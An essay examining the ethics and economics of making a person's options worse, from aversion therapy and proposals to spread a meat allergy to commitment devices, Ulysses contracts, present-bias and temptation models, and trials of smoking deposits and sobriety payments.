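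Later reviews found little sign that such treatment worked as intended. A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. In the early studies of aversive treatment, patients rarely became more attracted to women, and some responded less to sexual images of any kind. At best, the treatment made one option less appealing without improving the other. The reported harms included depression and suicidal feelings.

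In a 2004 study, Glenn Smith, Annie Bartlett and Michael King interviewed 29 people in Britain who had been treated for homosexuality. The treatment was not always aversive. Some had chosen it to avoid prison, but most had sought help because they were distressed by their attractions and under pressure from the people around them. Many later found happiness in same-sex relationships, but most were still distressed to some degree by what they had gone through. The interviews can't show how common such experiences were, since people who came forward may differ from those who didn't.

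By the time most of this evidence came in, psychiatrists had begun to reject the idea that homosexuality was an illness. The American Psychiatric Association voted in 1973 to stop listing it as a mental disorder. The following year Gerald Davison, then president of the main American association of behaviour therapists, argued that therapists should stop offering to change homosexual patients' orientation, even when patients asked them to. He thought the requests came largely from prejudice, and that therapists helped to confirm that prejudice by offering the treatment.

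Davison's argument is important because many patients had asked for the treatment and may have wanted, on reflection, to be heterosexual. If the only wrong were interfering with a mind without permission, patients who understood the treatment and freely asked for it would not have been wronged. Their requests mattered, because treating a man by force would have been worse. But a request doesn't oblige anyone to grant it, and a patient who believed that he was ill and that shocks could cure him was badly misinformed.

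Such a patient, like Nora, wanted to be rid of a desire. Alcohol can damage Nora's liver however kindly people treat her, but the man's troubles came mostly from other people, who might sack him, disown him or send him to prison. Lowering his attraction to men would have made him bear the burden of their wrongdoing.

This also shows a weakness in judging desires all things considered. If one weighs only the pleasure a desire brings against the harm that follows, a gay man's desires could have counted as bad in 1955 because the police might arrest him. Birks and Douglas could reply that harm caused by unjust laws shouldn't count, but then they would also need a theory of justice.

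Some therapists instead tried to raise the appeal of women by pairing pictures of them with sexual pleasure. This spared patients the shocks, but Davison's objection applies equally to it, and would apply even to a therapist who only talked to patients. So the aim was wrong in itself, although the shocks were also cruel and did harm of their own. Porat (2021), in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, reaches a similar conclusion about governments. He says very few people would want the state to change anyone's orientation, even if social welfare would be higher with everyone heterosexual, which he sees no good reason to believe.

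### Making people unable to eat meat

The case of meat is different because the main benefit goes to animals or the climate. Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012), in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, cite an estimate that livestock farming produces 18% of the world's greenhouse emissions. They note that many people want to give up red meat but lack the willpower. An emetic in the meat could create a lasting aversion, but they doubt that anyone but the strongly committed would take it. They instead suggest a patch, like a nicotine patch, that would cause a mild intolerance by priming the immune system to react to proteins in beef.

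The patch would be voluntary, perhaps with tax breaks for people who used it, and Liao and colleagues argue only that such ideas deserve consideration. Someone who wants to stop eating beef and applies the patch herself wouldn't be violating her own rights. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas*, a published reply, argues that a voluntary scheme would be either unjust or ineffective because each person may prefer to let others make the sacrifice. It argues that only compulsion would avoid both problems, but doesn't recommend compulsion. Fanciullo, in *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, thinks the case is stronger for enhancements that are also in people's own interest. That would favour making a low-emission life better for people over making beef worse.

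Parker Crutchfield and Blake Hereth discuss a compulsory version in *Beneficial Bloodsucking* (2025), which is about alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat that people can get from tick bites. According to the abstract, quoted in WMUK's *Controversy over WMed professors' paper on spreading tickborne disease leads to Snopes* (2026), if eating meat is morally impermissible, then so is trying to prevent the spread of the allergy.

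The hostile blog post *both stupid and evil*, by johnhowardroark, quotes Crutchfield and Hereth's Convergence Argument. They claim that an act is strongly pro tanto obligatory if it prevents the world from becoming significantly worse, violates nobody's rights and promotes virtuous action or character. They think spreading the allergy would meet all three conditions. They add that this isn't yet possible, but that researchers ought to develop ticks that could spread it.

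One of the two professors told The College Fix that the paper was a thought experiment and didn't endorse spreading the allergy (*Professors' paper about spreading tick-borne meat allergy in humans prompts backlash*). The argument is still worth examining because it defends making an option worse for people who haven't agreed to it.

The claim about rights is the weakest part of the argument. Crutchfield and Hereth say that spreading the allergy would *infringe* people's rights but not *violate* them, because an infringement is a justifiable transgression. But then we have to know whether spreading the allergy is justified before we can say that it violates nobody's rights, so the absence of a violation can't do much to justify it. The justification has to come from their comparison with vaccination. Ebert and Koeder reply in *Why It Is Wrong to Promote Alpha-Gal Syndrome* (2026) that vaccination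 protects the health of the people who receive it, whereas the allergy would give people a lifelong risk and no health benefit.

The risk is considerable. Shishido and Wormser (2025), in *A Review of Alpha-Gal Syndrome for the Infectious Diseases Practitioner*, report that reactions range from stomach trouble and hives to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill. Symptoms appear hours after a meal, and doctors can take years to identify the cause. A person can therefore go on eating beef and getting ill without connecting the two, so that she suffers from the allergy but her preference doesn't change.

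Avoiding red meat may not be enough either. *α‑Gal Causes Tick-Related Meat Allergies* (Zaraska, 2025) describes Sage Scott, a photographer in Missouri. Her worst symptoms stopped when she gave up red meat, but she still had rashes and joint pain. The earlier formula for lowering assumed that a person who chose the other option would escape the harm, but Scott escaped only part of it.

Ebert and Koeder also deny that the allergy would reduce suffering, because most people who avoid red meat eat more poultry and fish. Chickens are much smaller than cows, so more animals die for the same amount of food. Lowering an option can cause this problem whenever there are more than two options, because it doesn't determine what people choose instead. Suppose a person rates beef at 8, chicken at 7 and lentils at 5. Lowering beef by 4 would make her switch to chicken, whereas raising lentils by 4 would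 make her switch to lentils. Similarly, if Nora came to find wine disgusting, she might drink gin instead.

Their final objection is that people who avoid meat for fear of an allergic reaction are looking after themselves, not acting virtuously. This is a good answer to Crutchfield and Hereth's claim that the allergy would promote virtue, but a poor objection to lowering in general, because people who eat lentils for their taste aren't acting out of compassion either. Ebert (2026), in *Why making people allergic to meat isn’t the solution*, recommends developing better alternatives to animal products, which would also change what people eat without requiring compassion.

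Such alternatives make an option more attractive without changing the person, and they wrong nobody. A tick whose harmless bite made lentils taste wonderful would leave people healthy and enjoying their dinners, but anyone who released it would still be altering their bodies and tastes without asking them. The main wrong in spreading the allergy would therefore be the same interference, made much worse by the illness. Ebert and Koeder do not object to the aim behind spreading it, which they share.

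The allergy interferes mainly with the body. Someone who has it may crave steak as much as ever, so her mind could be as free as before. A right over her mind would protect her only if the allergy also put her off the taste. Otherwise, she would have to rely on her right over her body.

### Fines and bans

A paternalist might reply that governments routinely make options worse. A fine makes riding a motorcycle without a helmet worse, and a ban on a drug makes it unavailable or adds the risk of prison. The paternalist could then ask why the state may fine a rider £100 for her own good but may not make her feel queasy when she rides without a helmet.

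One answer is that a fine, like Nora's forfeit, leaves a person's tastes as they were. Porat calls a preference *external* if it depends on other people's threats or promises, and *internal* if it comes from the person herself. The rider can still love the wind in her hair, pay the fine when she thinks the ride is worth it, and campaign to repeal the law. If a drug had removed her liking for riding bareheaded, she might see no reason to campaign. Interfering with people's minds is therefore more dangerous when a government does it, because it can weaken the opposition that would hold the government to account.

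This answer doesn't show that fines are harmless. Birks and Douglas acknowledge that closing off someone's options also fails to treat her as an autonomous agent. A heavy enough fine could ruin her, and she might sensibly prefer a few minutes of nausea. If the nausea didn't change her tastes, it would be more like a fine imposed on her body, and the same objection would apply to it as to the meat allergy.

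Porat also doubts that the state can leave people's internal preferences alone. Laws, schools and the distribution of resources shape what people want from birth, so he thinks it may sometimes be better for the state to shape preferences deliberately and openly, where the public and the courts can examine what it does. But he notes that someone could reply that unintended changes may be inevitable without justifying intended ones. Openness also helps less with a drug than with a school curriculum, because pupils can argue with what they are taught, while a drug works even on people who disagree with it.

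The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *weak* paternalists, who would interfere only with how people pursue their own ends, from *strong* paternalists, who would also interfere with ends they think mistaken. A weak paternalist could require a helmet for a rider who cares more about safety than about feeling the wind, but not for one who cares more about the wind.

Nora cares more about being sober than about drinking, so a weak paternalist could defend lowering the value of drinking even on a Friday night when she objected. But the same argument would also justify locking up the wine or fining her. To justify making her disgusted by wine, he would have to show that changing things outside her mind would not be enough, and explain why he didn't ask her on Sunday morning, when she might have agreed.

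## Why people make their own options worse

On Sunday morning Nora may ask for a treatment that she will refuse on Friday night. The four views disagree about whose standard applies when that happens. If only the resulting welfare counts, her request and refusal matter only as evidence about how her life would go. If the standard is her existing desires, we have to specify when those desires must exist, because on Sunday she wants to be sober on Friday, but on Friday she wants to drink. If the standard is what she endorses on reflection, her request probably takes priority, since she is more likely to reflect on a Sunday morning than with a drink in front of her. If creating an aversion without permission wrongs her, her Sunday permission matters a great deal, but patients can usually withdraw consent, and she has done so by Friday.

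### Schelling on self-command

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes people who know what they will choose later but would choose differently if they could decide now. When Schelling expects to want to watch a film at night, he asks for a hotel room without a television, though someone with that expectation would usually book a room with one. He says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

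Schelling says that such people behave as if two selves took turns in control. Someone planning her week usually divides her time among her changing moods, as a parent divides things among children. A smoker who wants to quit can't do this so easily. Sometimes she wants a cigarette and at other times she wants never to smoke again, but she is never in both states at once, so she can't work out a compromise. Schelling claims only that people act as if they had two selves, though he wonders whether some might literally have more than one.

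Many of the devices Schelling collects remove an option or keep it at a distance, such as keeping no liquor in the house. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* adds letting somebody else hold the car keys and ordering lunch in advance. Other devices leave the option open but make it worse, as when people take drugs that will make them sick if they drink, or bet their friends that they won't smoke. Some smokers carry no cigarettes and have to ask other people for each one, which Schelling describes in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) as paying a higher price. Nora can clear the wine out of her kitchen but not out of the shops, so making drinking worse for herself may be the closest she can get to removing the option.

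She could make sobriety more attractive instead, say by buying herself a £20 dinner every sober evening. But she would have to pay for every dinner, and on Friday nothing would stop her from having both the dinner and the wine. A £50 forfeit costs her nothing if it keeps her sober, because she never has to pay it. This is probably the simplest reason people who want to control themselves so often choose penalties.

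A forfeit requires somebody to collect it. Schelling points out that a bet with a real friend puts respect at stake more than money, and that a large bet with anyone else is hard to enforce. American law, as he describes it, enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself. The recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, and in a promise to oneself the two are the same person. Someone who checks in to a weight-loss camp can make her payment conditional on the camp keeping her there, but the camp can't hold her once she asks to leave.

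Schelling imagines laws that would change this. People could register as ineligible to buy alcohol, or sign contracts that they could not later release the other party from. He thinks the strongest objection is that other people would start to demand such commitments. A Los Angeles judge offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilised. Schelling says this gave her a free option only if the judge would have sentenced her to six months without the offer. He recommends cautious experiments, and thinks the dangers are smallest when people don't depend on the government to enforce their commitments.

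### Ulysses and the Sirens

*The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a famous commitment device from literature. Homer's Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so he can hear the song without going to the Sirens.

The wax keeps the crew from wanting to go to the Sirens, while the rope stops Ulysses from going even though he longs to. Neither is lowering, because neither makes going any worse. Lowering would be like giving Ulysses a potion that made the song sound hideous. He would be safe without the rope, but he would lose the pleasure of listening, which was his reason for using the rope.

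Jon Elster named a book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), after the story. Typically, one self plans ahead and arranges to restrict the other, while the other thinks only about the current episode. According to Schelling, Elster proposes treating the self that plans ahead as the authentic one. On Sunday, Nora thinks about Friday and arranges a forfeit, but on Friday she does nothing to restrict what she can do on Sunday. Elster would therefore identify her with the self that arranges the forfeit.

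The asymmetry is real, but it is weak evidence of authority, because being good at planning doesn't show that a plan deserves to succeed. People also plan to satisfy cravings, for instance when they hide bottles around the house. Schelling worries that the wrong self might act first, so that Mr Hyde legally obliges Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion. He also mentions girls with anorexia who learned to control their food intake by vomiting and now can't stop, a case he thinks challenges people's usual sympathy for abstinence.

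Schelling doubts that a person must have one authentic self. He imagines someone who pleads every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody took the plea seriously. The plea and the relief may both be genuine. If so, anyone who has to respond faces something more like a question of fairness between two people with opposite needs than a question of what the person really wants.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

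A *Ulysses contract*, or self-binding directive, instructs clinicians to treat a person during a future episode of mental illness even if she refuses. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes J.S., whose usual medication was keeping him well when he agreed to try an experimental drug. He first had to stop his usual medication, and when he did, he became psychotic and refused the new drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent didn't override his refusal, so the unit withdrew him from the programme. When he was back on his medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

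Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles on such contracts. The most common argument in favour, made in 38 articles, was that the contracts promote patients' autonomy, and the most common argument against, made in 26, was that they reduce it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that both can be true, because autonomy can mean either living by one's higher-order desires and long-term plans or being free to do what one wants at the time. Enforcing J.S.'s consent would have given him more autonomy in the first sense but less in the second.

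Critics compare the contracts to selling oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill thought an agreement to become a slave was void because the person would be giving up the liberty that made her agreement count. The objection is weaker if a contract applies only after the patient has lost the mental capacity to decide about treatment. Stephenson and colleagues recommend trials of contracts limited in this way, with checks on the patient's capacity both when she writes the contract and when clinicians use it.

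Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea. Of the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 411 said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. But 26 of the 65 opponents who gave reasons said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it. Most respondents were presumably not in an episode, so the results mainly show what people think when they might sign a contract, not when they would be refusing treatment under it.

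The argument that a contract wrongs the later self is strongest when she is still competent. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, discuss patients who ask for compulsory care because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. Some people call this self-paternalism and consider it harmless because the patient chose it, but Lundahl and colleagues reply that a clinician may still end up restraining or medicating a competent person who has changed her mind. They accept compulsory care for a patient who can't decide for herself and would benefit. But people with this disorder usually remain competent in a crisis, and a hospital stay may do them little good or even harm. Lundahl and colleagues take no position on other diagnoses.

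One reply is that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who is competent to refuse treatment may still have understood more when she signed the contract. Another is Davis's (2008) argument, in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse*, that respecting a patient's autonomy doesn't mean obeying her past wishes or merely satisfying her current ones.

On Friday night Nora knows what wine does to her and wants it anyway. She isn't psychotic, so a contract that let a clinic lock her up would face the objection about competent people. A forfeit or an aversive drug is easier to defend, because nobody has to restrain her. She can still drink and accept the consequence, and a forfeit leaves her free to think whatever she likes about having signed it. But if she has given herself a lasting disgust, she can't drink as she used to, even if she later decides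 she was wrong to do so.

### A drink tonight and a cost tomorrow

Economists have tried to specify when restricting one's own options helps. The simplest model is *present bias*, in which a person gives extra weight to the present. Suppose an evening of drinking gives Nora 8 units of benefit at the time and takes away 5 the next day, while a sober evening gives her 5 and takes away nothing. If she counted every day equally, drinking would be worth 3 and sobriety 5. But she counts everything in the future at half its value.

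| When she compares them | Drinking | Sober evening |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| On the night | 8 − 5/2 = 5.5 | 5 |

The day before, she prefers to be sober. On the night, the pleasure counts in full and the hangover still counts half, so she drinks. Her preference reverses because she counts today in full and halves tomorrow and the day after equally. If she instead halved the value of things with each day's delay, she would still care less about the future, but her preference would not reverse. The day before, drinking would score 8/2 − 5/4 = 2.75 and sobriety would score 2.5, so she would prefer to drink at both times.

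An immediate penalty of more than 0.5 for drinking makes Nora stay sober. With a penalty of 1, drinking scores 4.5 on the night and sobriety still scores 5, so she never incurs the penalty and ends up with 5 instead of 3. Making an option worse can't help someone who always picks what is best for her, but it helps Nora because on the night she scores drinking at 5.5 when it is worth only 3.

A penalty due the next day has to exceed 1, because she halves it too. Nausea within minutes of drinking therefore deters her more than an equally bad fine collected next week. A hangover is a large penalty for drinking, but it comes too late to deter her.

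A penalty doesn't always work, though. Suppose that with probability *q* her craving is so strong that she drinks despite a penalty of 1. On those nights she gets 8 − 5 − 1 = 2, and on the others she gets 5. Her expected welfare, counting every day equally, is

5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q,

compared with 3 if there is no penalty. The penalty therefore harms her if *q* is more than two thirds. For a penalty of size *P*, it does harm if *q* is more than 2/(2 + P). A penalty of 6 must fail on no more than a quarter of nights to be worth having. A harsher penalty will presumably fail less often, but if it hardly reduces the number of nights on which she drinks, it mainly increases what she suffers on them.

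Nora also has to foresee that her preferences will change. According to *Procrastination Talk, 15 October 2014*, a set of lecture slides, behavioural economists explain procrastination by present bias and possibly by naivety about what one will choose later. If Nora believes on Thursday that she will see things the same way on Friday, she expects to stay sober and has no reason to sign up to a penalty. If she only partly foresees the change, she may end up worse off than if she had signed nothing. Suppose she thinks that on the night she will count the hangover at 55% of its size, but she will actually count it at 50%. She predicts that drinking will score 8 − 2.75 = 5.25 and signs up to a penalty of 0.4, which looks sufficient. On the night, drinking scores 5.5 − 0.4 = 5.1, so she drinks, incurs the penalty and gets 2.6 instead of the 3 she would have got without it.

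### The effort of resisting

In the present-bias model, staying sober takes no effort once the penalty is in place. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) instead treats resisting temptation as effortful. The paper describes someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. She would rather go to a restaurant that has no hamburgers than to one that serves both meals, even if she would order the vegetarian meal at either, because at the second she would have to resist the hamburger.

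They give each option two numbers. One, *u*, measures how good it is according to the ranking she has when she can commit herself in advance. The other, *v*, measures how tempting it is at the time. She chooses the option with the highest total, u + v, and the value to her of facing a menu of options is

max(u + v) − max(v).

If she picks the most tempting option, its *v* cancels out and the menu is worth that option's *u*. If she picks something else, the menu is worth the *u* of her choice minus the cost of self-control, which is the highest *v* on the menu minus the *v* of her choice.

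Let sobriety have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and let drinking have *u* = 3 and *v* = 1.5. The totals are 5 and 4.5, so Nora stays sober, but the menu is worth only 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 because she spends the evening resisting. If drinking had *v* = 3 instead, its total would be 6 and she would give in. The table shows the effect of various changes in each case.

| | Pull of 1.5 | Pull of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Sober, 3.5 | Drinks, 3 |
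| Cutting the *u* of drinking from 3 to 1 | Sober, 3.5 | Sober, 2 |
| Removing the pull of drinking | Sober, 5 | Sober, 5 |
| Raising the *u* of sobriety from 5 to 7 | Sober, 5.5 | Sober, 4 |

Making drinking worse without making it less tempting doesn't help her if she was already resisting. If she was giving in, it makes her sober but leaves her worse off, because she swaps an evening worth 3 for one worth 2 (5 minus 3 for the effort of self-control). Whatever the numbers, cutting *u* can never increase the value of the menu, because it can't raise the highest total and doesn't affect the highest *v*.

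Removing the pull helps Nora as much as clearing every bottle out of the house. When the pull is strong, removing it also helps her more than raising the value of a sober evening by 2, which would make the evening more enjoyable but leave her still having to resist the pull. Weakening a strong pull slightly doesn't help her. If it falls from 3 to 2.5, she still drinks and still gets 3. She gains only once it falls below 2.

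Gul and Pesendorfer also describe people who can't resist temptation. These people always take the most tempting option, but *u* still measures how good that option is for them. If Nora is like this, and the *u* of drinking is cut from 3 to 1, she still drinks but gets 1 instead of 3.

The formula depends on a condition called *set betweenness*. If a person likes one menu at least as much as another, she must rank the combined menu between them. This fits the idea that only the most tempting option takes effort to resist. Suppose Nora could also have gin, which has a pull of 1.2. Removing the pull of wine would then raise the value of her evening only from 3.5 to 3.8, because she would still have to resist the gin.

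But temptations might add up. If resisting both drinks lowered the evening's value by 2.7, to 2.3, the evening would be worth less than one with either drink alone, and set betweenness would be false. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge this possibility and exclude it to keep the model simple. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation, including some that may matter in practice.

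Another difficulty is that, in the model, an option can't tempt someone unless it's on the menu, but Ulysses strains at the ropes even though he can't reach the Sirens. Clearing the wine out of the house is worth the full 5 to Nora only if she then stops thinking about it.

### Which kinds of lowering the models support

If Nora's problem is present bias, she has reason to want a penalty that comes immediately, is large enough to change her mind and rarely fails. Her tastes don't have to change. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has reason to reduce the temptation itself, but not to want a penalty that leaves it as strong as before. Conditioned disgust that removed the temptation would be worth 5 to her even if it also reduced the *u* of drinking, since she wouldn't be drinking anyway. A drug that dulled the craving without making her ill would be just as good, and safer if she did drink.

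Whether Nora's £50 forfeit is justified under both models therefore depends on what her evenings are like after she signs it. If she stops thinking about wine because drinking is now too expensive, the forfeit has reduced her temptation and is justified under both. If she sits at home wanting a drink and thinking about the £50, it is justified only under the present-bias model, and only because that model leaves out her craving. The same question arises about a drug that makes her ill when she drinks. Knowing that wine will make her sick may stop her thinking about it, or she may want it as much as before and also be afraid of it.

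Neither model includes much about what she could do for herself during those hours. *“Eyes Open” Self Control* (2012) criticises recent economic models of self-control for not describing how a person's motives interact while the temptation is present.

### Is the earlier self right?

Both models favour the preferences Nora has when she makes plans. In the present-bias calculation, sobriety beats drinking by 5 to 3 because every day counts equally, which ranks the evenings as she does on Thursday. By the score she uses on Friday night, a successful penalty leaves her 0.5 worse off. According to the lecture slides on procrastination, present bias is a bias only relative to the standard economic model of a fully rational person. Someone who thinks pleasure matters most at the moment one feels it will not regard that model as neutral.

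Gul and Pesendorfer see this problem in earlier work, such as the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 model of a person whose preferences change over time. If her later preferences count too, removing an option she will want can never be a clear improvement, because it makes her later self worse off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences don't change. She dislikes temptation throughout, so removing it clearly benefits her. But *u* is by definition the ranking she would follow if she could commit herself in advance. Nora's choice of a pub without wine shows that she has such a ranking on Thursday, but not that the ranking is correct.

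Nora doesn't want to drink the wine on Thursday or on Saturday, when she has the headache, and wants it only for a few hours on Friday. This is a limited defence of restraining herself on Friday, because she doesn't have to give anything up on the other two days. On Thursday she hasn't yet started wanting the wine, and on Saturday the pleasure is over. Schelling makes a similar point about a film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life, although he begs them not to. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since Ahab would thank them afterwards. He later doubted that the thanks prove anything, because a person who isn't in pain is poorly placed to judge whether the pain was worth it. He concluded that he was siding with the later Ahab against the Ahab in pain, and that he had no way to measure one against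 the other.

The planner may also have the wrong values. *Addressing Akrasia in Childhood, Adolescent and Young Adult Cancer Survivors* suggests that clinicians shouldn't assume patients who don't follow medical advice lack willpower, because some may care deeply about fulfilment now and less about the long term. Preferences can also change as people learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a woman who asks her software assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and warns that always judging by a person's initial preferences can prevent important changes in those preferences.

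Even a planner with the right values can't foresee everything. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a forfeit if he smokes and then learns that he is dying of something else. Or suppose an old friend of Nora's turns up on Friday, and an evening of drinking with her would be worth 12 to Nora at the time. Counting the hangover, it would be worth 7, which is still more than the 5 she would get by staying sober. With a penalty of 1, she would drink, pay the penalty and get 6. With a penalty of 10, she would stay sober and get 5. The less sure Nora is on Sunday that staying sober will still be best on Friday, the more reason she has to choose a small penalty.

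## Evidence from deposits, penalties, taxes and warnings

Nora's £50 forfeit is worth agreeing to only if it usually keeps her sober, and the failure rate used so far was invented. Economists and doctors have measured such rates for smoking, drinking, saving and exercise by offering people contracts under which they lose money if they fail. The contracts make an option more expensive without interfering with anyone's mind, so they are a poor test of the view that creating an aversion wrongs a person, but a better test of the other three views.

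### A reward or a deposit

*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to directly comparing making one option better with making the other worse. The trial enrolled 2,538 people who worked for the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or had a friend or relative there. All smoked at least five cigarettes a day and were interested in ways to stop. One group got only the usual help, such as quitting guides. Others could earn about $800 by staying off cigarettes for six months. The rest had to deposit $150 of their own money first, and could receive the same total, including their deposit, if they quit.

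| | Quits | Keeps smoking | Gain from quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +$800 | $0 | $800 |
| Deposit | +$650 | −$150 | $800 |

Both amounts in the second row are $150 lower than in the first, so the financial gain from quitting is the same. Compared with the usual help, the deposit programme makes quitting $650 better and smoking $150 worse, so it is mostly raising, with some lowering. Halpern and colleagues also tested each programme in groups of six, with payouts that depended on how many members quit. The group versions did about as well as the individual ones.

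Of the people offered a reward, 90.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered a deposit. Laboratory tests confirmed that 15.7% of those offered a reward stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 10.2% of those offered a deposit and 6.0% of those offered the usual help. These percentages include people who turned the offer down.

Among those who accepted, the order was reversed, and 52.3% of the people with deposits quit, compared with 17.1% of those with rewards. This comparison favours deposits, because someone willing to stake $150 is probably keener to quit. But Halpern and colleagues assigned the programmes at random, so about 13.7% of the people in the reward groups must also have been willing to accept a deposit. They estimated that, among such people, deposits raised the quitting rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did. The unadjusted gap was 35 points,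 so more than half of it seems to have come from differences in who accepted. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 22.8 points, but it fits the common finding that people try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

If only the resulting welfare counts, the trial favours offering everyone rewards. More people quit with rewards than with deposits, and nobody offered rewards lost money by continuing to smoke. But somebody has to pay for the rewards, and deposits cost less per successful quitter.

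The low acceptance rate matters more for the endorsement view. Everyone in the trial was interested in quitting, but most refused to risk losing $150 if they kept smoking. Some may not have had $150 to spare, and others may have doubted that they would succeed. A doctor therefore can't assume that someone who wants to quit agrees to have smoking made worse for her. For the minority who did agree, lowering seems to have served their aim better than raising alone would have.

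Neither programme's effect lasted well. About half of those who had stayed off cigarettes for six months did not prove they were still abstinent at twelve months, and only the reward programmes still had a measurable advantage over the usual help. Later research on rewards is mostly encouraging. *Vaping cessation interventions*, a review of randomised trials, cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies with 21,600 participants, which found high-certainty evidence that incentives help people stop smoking in the long term. The vaping review also cites a 2024 trial that gave 320 people on low incomes counselling and medication, with or without payments for abstinence. The payments made no significant difference to quit rates at 26 weeks.

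### Paying for a penalty

A smoker choosing between Halpern's two programmes would be $150 better off with the reward than with the deposit, whether or not she quit. If she chose the deposit, she would in effect be paying $150 for the extra pressure to quit. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested whether people will make this kind of choice.

Schilbach studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who typically had three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks they came to an office each evening and took a breath test. Some received 90 rupees per visit whatever the result. Others received 120 rupees if they were sober and 60 if they had been drinking. A third group could choose between the sobriety payments and flat payments of up to 150 rupees.

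| | Arrives sober | Arrives after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flat payment | 150 rupees | 150 rupees |
| Sobriety payments | 120 rupees | 60 rupees |

About a third of the men chose the sobriety payments over a flat 150 rupees. This meant losing 30 rupees if they came sober and 90 if they didn't, or between 10% and 30% of a day's earnings. They made both options worse for themselves, but made drinking worse by more. About half chose the sobriety payments over a flat 120 rupees, which would cost them nothing as long as they always came sober.

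This is hard to explain if people drink only as much as they think best, because they would then never pay to make their own drinking more expensive. Paying to restrict one's own choices is also unusual. In an earlier experiment that Schilbach cites, 59% of American students would restrict their later choices for free, but only 9% would pay 25 cents to do so. The drivers had drunk heavily for years, so they may have known their weakness better than the students did. They had also tried the sobriety payments before choosing them.

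Men with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to pick the sobriety payments. The pattern resembles Nora's change of mind between Sunday morning and Friday night. But Schilbach points out that the payments may have been worth more to men who found it easier to arrive sober, so the pattern doesn't show that alcohol changed the men's choices.

### Self-knowledge or confusion

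Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give reasons to doubt that such choices show people know their own weaknesses and have thought about how to deal with them. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer could never pay more than the first. Even so, 64% accepted it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

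Carrera and colleagues then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few gym members can have needed help to exercise less, yet between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Some may have had reasons for wanting each, but it is much more likely that many misjudged the offers' value or felt that they ought to accept. Carrera and colleagues checked whether people had confused the two kinds of contract and concluded that this did not explain the results.

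They also told some members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits. Fewer of these members signed up for contracts to go more, although the information might have increased demand if that demand came from self-knowledge. The drop might be a sensible reaction, since someone who realises she will probably miss the target has less reason to bet on reaching it. If that is why demand fell, some of the original demand came from overconfidence.

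The members were at least partly aware of their problem. Carrera and colleagues asked how much they would pay for a small reward per visit, and their answers suggested that they valued getting themselves to go at $1.78 to $3.00 a visit, beyond the money they expected to earn. But the people who valued this most were no more likely to sign the contracts.

For most of the rickshaw drivers, self-knowledge seems a better explanation than confusion. Schilbach couldn't make the same check for confusion, because he did not offer payments for arriving drunk. But he tested the men's understanding before they chose, and their demand for the sobriety payments rose slightly over the three weeks, when mistakes should have become rarer. Men whose sobriety had improved under the payments also tended to be more willing to give up money for them. Some men may still have chosen what they thought the researchers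 wanted.

The gym results suggest that many people sign without much reflection, so a signature is weaker evidence of endorsement than it looks. A clinic relying on Nora's consent could ask her what she thinks would happen if the penalty failed, and perhaps let her try it for a week before she commits.

### What changed and what did not

Drivers offered the sobriety payments were about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive at the office sober. They reported about one drink fewer before the visit than men on flat payments, who reported almost three. But over the whole day they reported only about 0.3 drinks fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of those who responded to the payments had moved their drinking to later in the evening.

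A penalty affects only what it covers. If Nora's forfeit applied until midnight, she might start drinking just after midnight. The delay still helped the drivers, who saved over 50% more at the office than men on flat payments, although their earnings did not change significantly. Schilbach thinks being sober helped them plan. In support of this, an account that prevented early withdrawals increased saving among men without the sobriety payments but had no additional effect on men who had them.

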